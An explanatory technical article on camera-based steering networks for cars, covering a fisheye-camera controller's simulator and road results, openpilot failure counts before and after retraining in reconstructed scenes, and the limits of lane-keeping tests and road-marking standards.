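Developers who build their own controller know what data it was trained on. For *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues, 2018), engineers from the parts maker Valeo and researchers in Paris trained a network similar to DAVE-2 on more than 200 hours of driving around the city. The camera sat in the front bumper and covered 190 degrees. Software used this view to generate off-centre training images, for which DAVE-2 had needed side cameras.

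In a simulator built from recorded video, averaging the steering of five networks gave the best result. Autonomy was 99.5% on urban roads, 98.7% on highways and country roads, and 87.5% in sharp turns. By NVIDIA's autonomy formula, these scores correspond to about 3 interventions in 56 minutes of urban driving, 5 in 39 minutes on the faster roads, and 10 in 8 minutes of sharp turns. Cropping the images less, which gave the network a wider view, increased interventions by around 80%, which fits the advice to crop out the surroundings.

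The first drives in a real car went worse than expected because the test car's camera had a different calibration from the one on the recording car. A small error of this kind can matter a great deal. The steering labels corrected a sideways error with a gain of 12/v and a heading error with a gain of 5.3, where v is the speed. If faulty calibration makes the road appear turned by an angle θ, the car settles where the two corrections cancel:

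e = 5.3θ/(12/v) ≈ 0.44vθ.

An error of 2 degrees moves the car about 0.2 metres off centre at 50 kilometres per hour, and more than twice as far at highway speed.

The team used the simulator to find calibration settings that made the two cars' pictures match. The car then drove on roads absent from the training data and handled different light and weather. A second car with the same network drove in the United States, although all the training data came from France. These results are encouraging, but the paper gives no distances or intervention counts for the road drives.

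A later version of the network, trained further on a test track, became more sensitive to light. It drove reliably only after the team had recorded the track at different times of day and in different weather. The original data was far more varied, so the narrow additional training seems to have made the network less tolerant of such changes.

### openpilot in reconstructed scenes

Because openpilot's model is public, researchers can also retrain it and see which failures disappear. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested the model in AlpaSim, a simulator that uses neural networks to reconstruct real scenes and render them from the virtual car's position. The table shows what ended the failed runs in 433 scenes.

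| Version | Left the road or route | Front collision | Other | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| After training on recorded human driving | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| After closed-loop training as well | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |

Before closed-loop training, openpilot had lateral failures in 132 of 433 scenes, more than three times the number of front collisions. This is not a rate of lane departures in ordinary driving, because the scenes include turns at junctions and the shipped model can't follow a route. A lateral failure could also mean that the car stayed on a road but strayed at least 4 metres from the planned route. Gao and colleagues add that models not trained in the simulator score low partly because its images differ from real ones.

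Gao and colleagues froze the part of the network that processes images and retrained only about 5% of the weights, adding inputs for the route and the car's recent motion. Lateral failures fell from 132 to 16. The frozen part must already have supplied enough information to steer correctly in most of those scenes, even though they were reconstructions. Before retraining, the network mainly lacked a route to follow and practice at correcting mistakes.

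In the closed-loop training, the network drove and a program with a map supplied the path back to the lane, much as in DAgger. Leaving these corrections out of the final round of training lowered the average score by 0.117 on a scale from 0 to 1. The corrections helped most in turns. Scores for following a lane in town and cruising on a highway reached 0.96, but those also come from reconstructed scenes, so they aren't estimates of reliability on public roads.

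### What official tests and marking rules cover

Official tests of lane keeping mainly check whether the car crosses the line. In the 2019 protocol of Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety programme, a car passed if it didn't cross the inner edge of the lane marking by more than a set distance. Reddy and colleagues criticise this pass-or-fail approach because it doesn't measure how the car behaves before it reaches the line. The protocol also used only straight roads, so it didn't cover the change in view on a bend or the steering limits that a sharp bend can expose.

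Wang and colleagues note that UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, and the EU's vehicle safety rules focus on what the car can do rather than setting standards for roads. A car can therefore meet these rules and still encounter lane markings much fainter than those it was tested on.

Since 2024, the US national manual has required markings on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more to have a retroreflectivity of at least 50 millicandelas per square metre per lux. That minimum applies in dry conditions, so it doesn't ensure that a line remains visible on a wet road at night, where the Dutch cars had the most trouble. The Minnesota transport department's *pavement markings to support automated vehicles* (2025) explains that marking styles largely follow the needs of human eyesight and that it is still unclear how the needs of automated vehicles differ.
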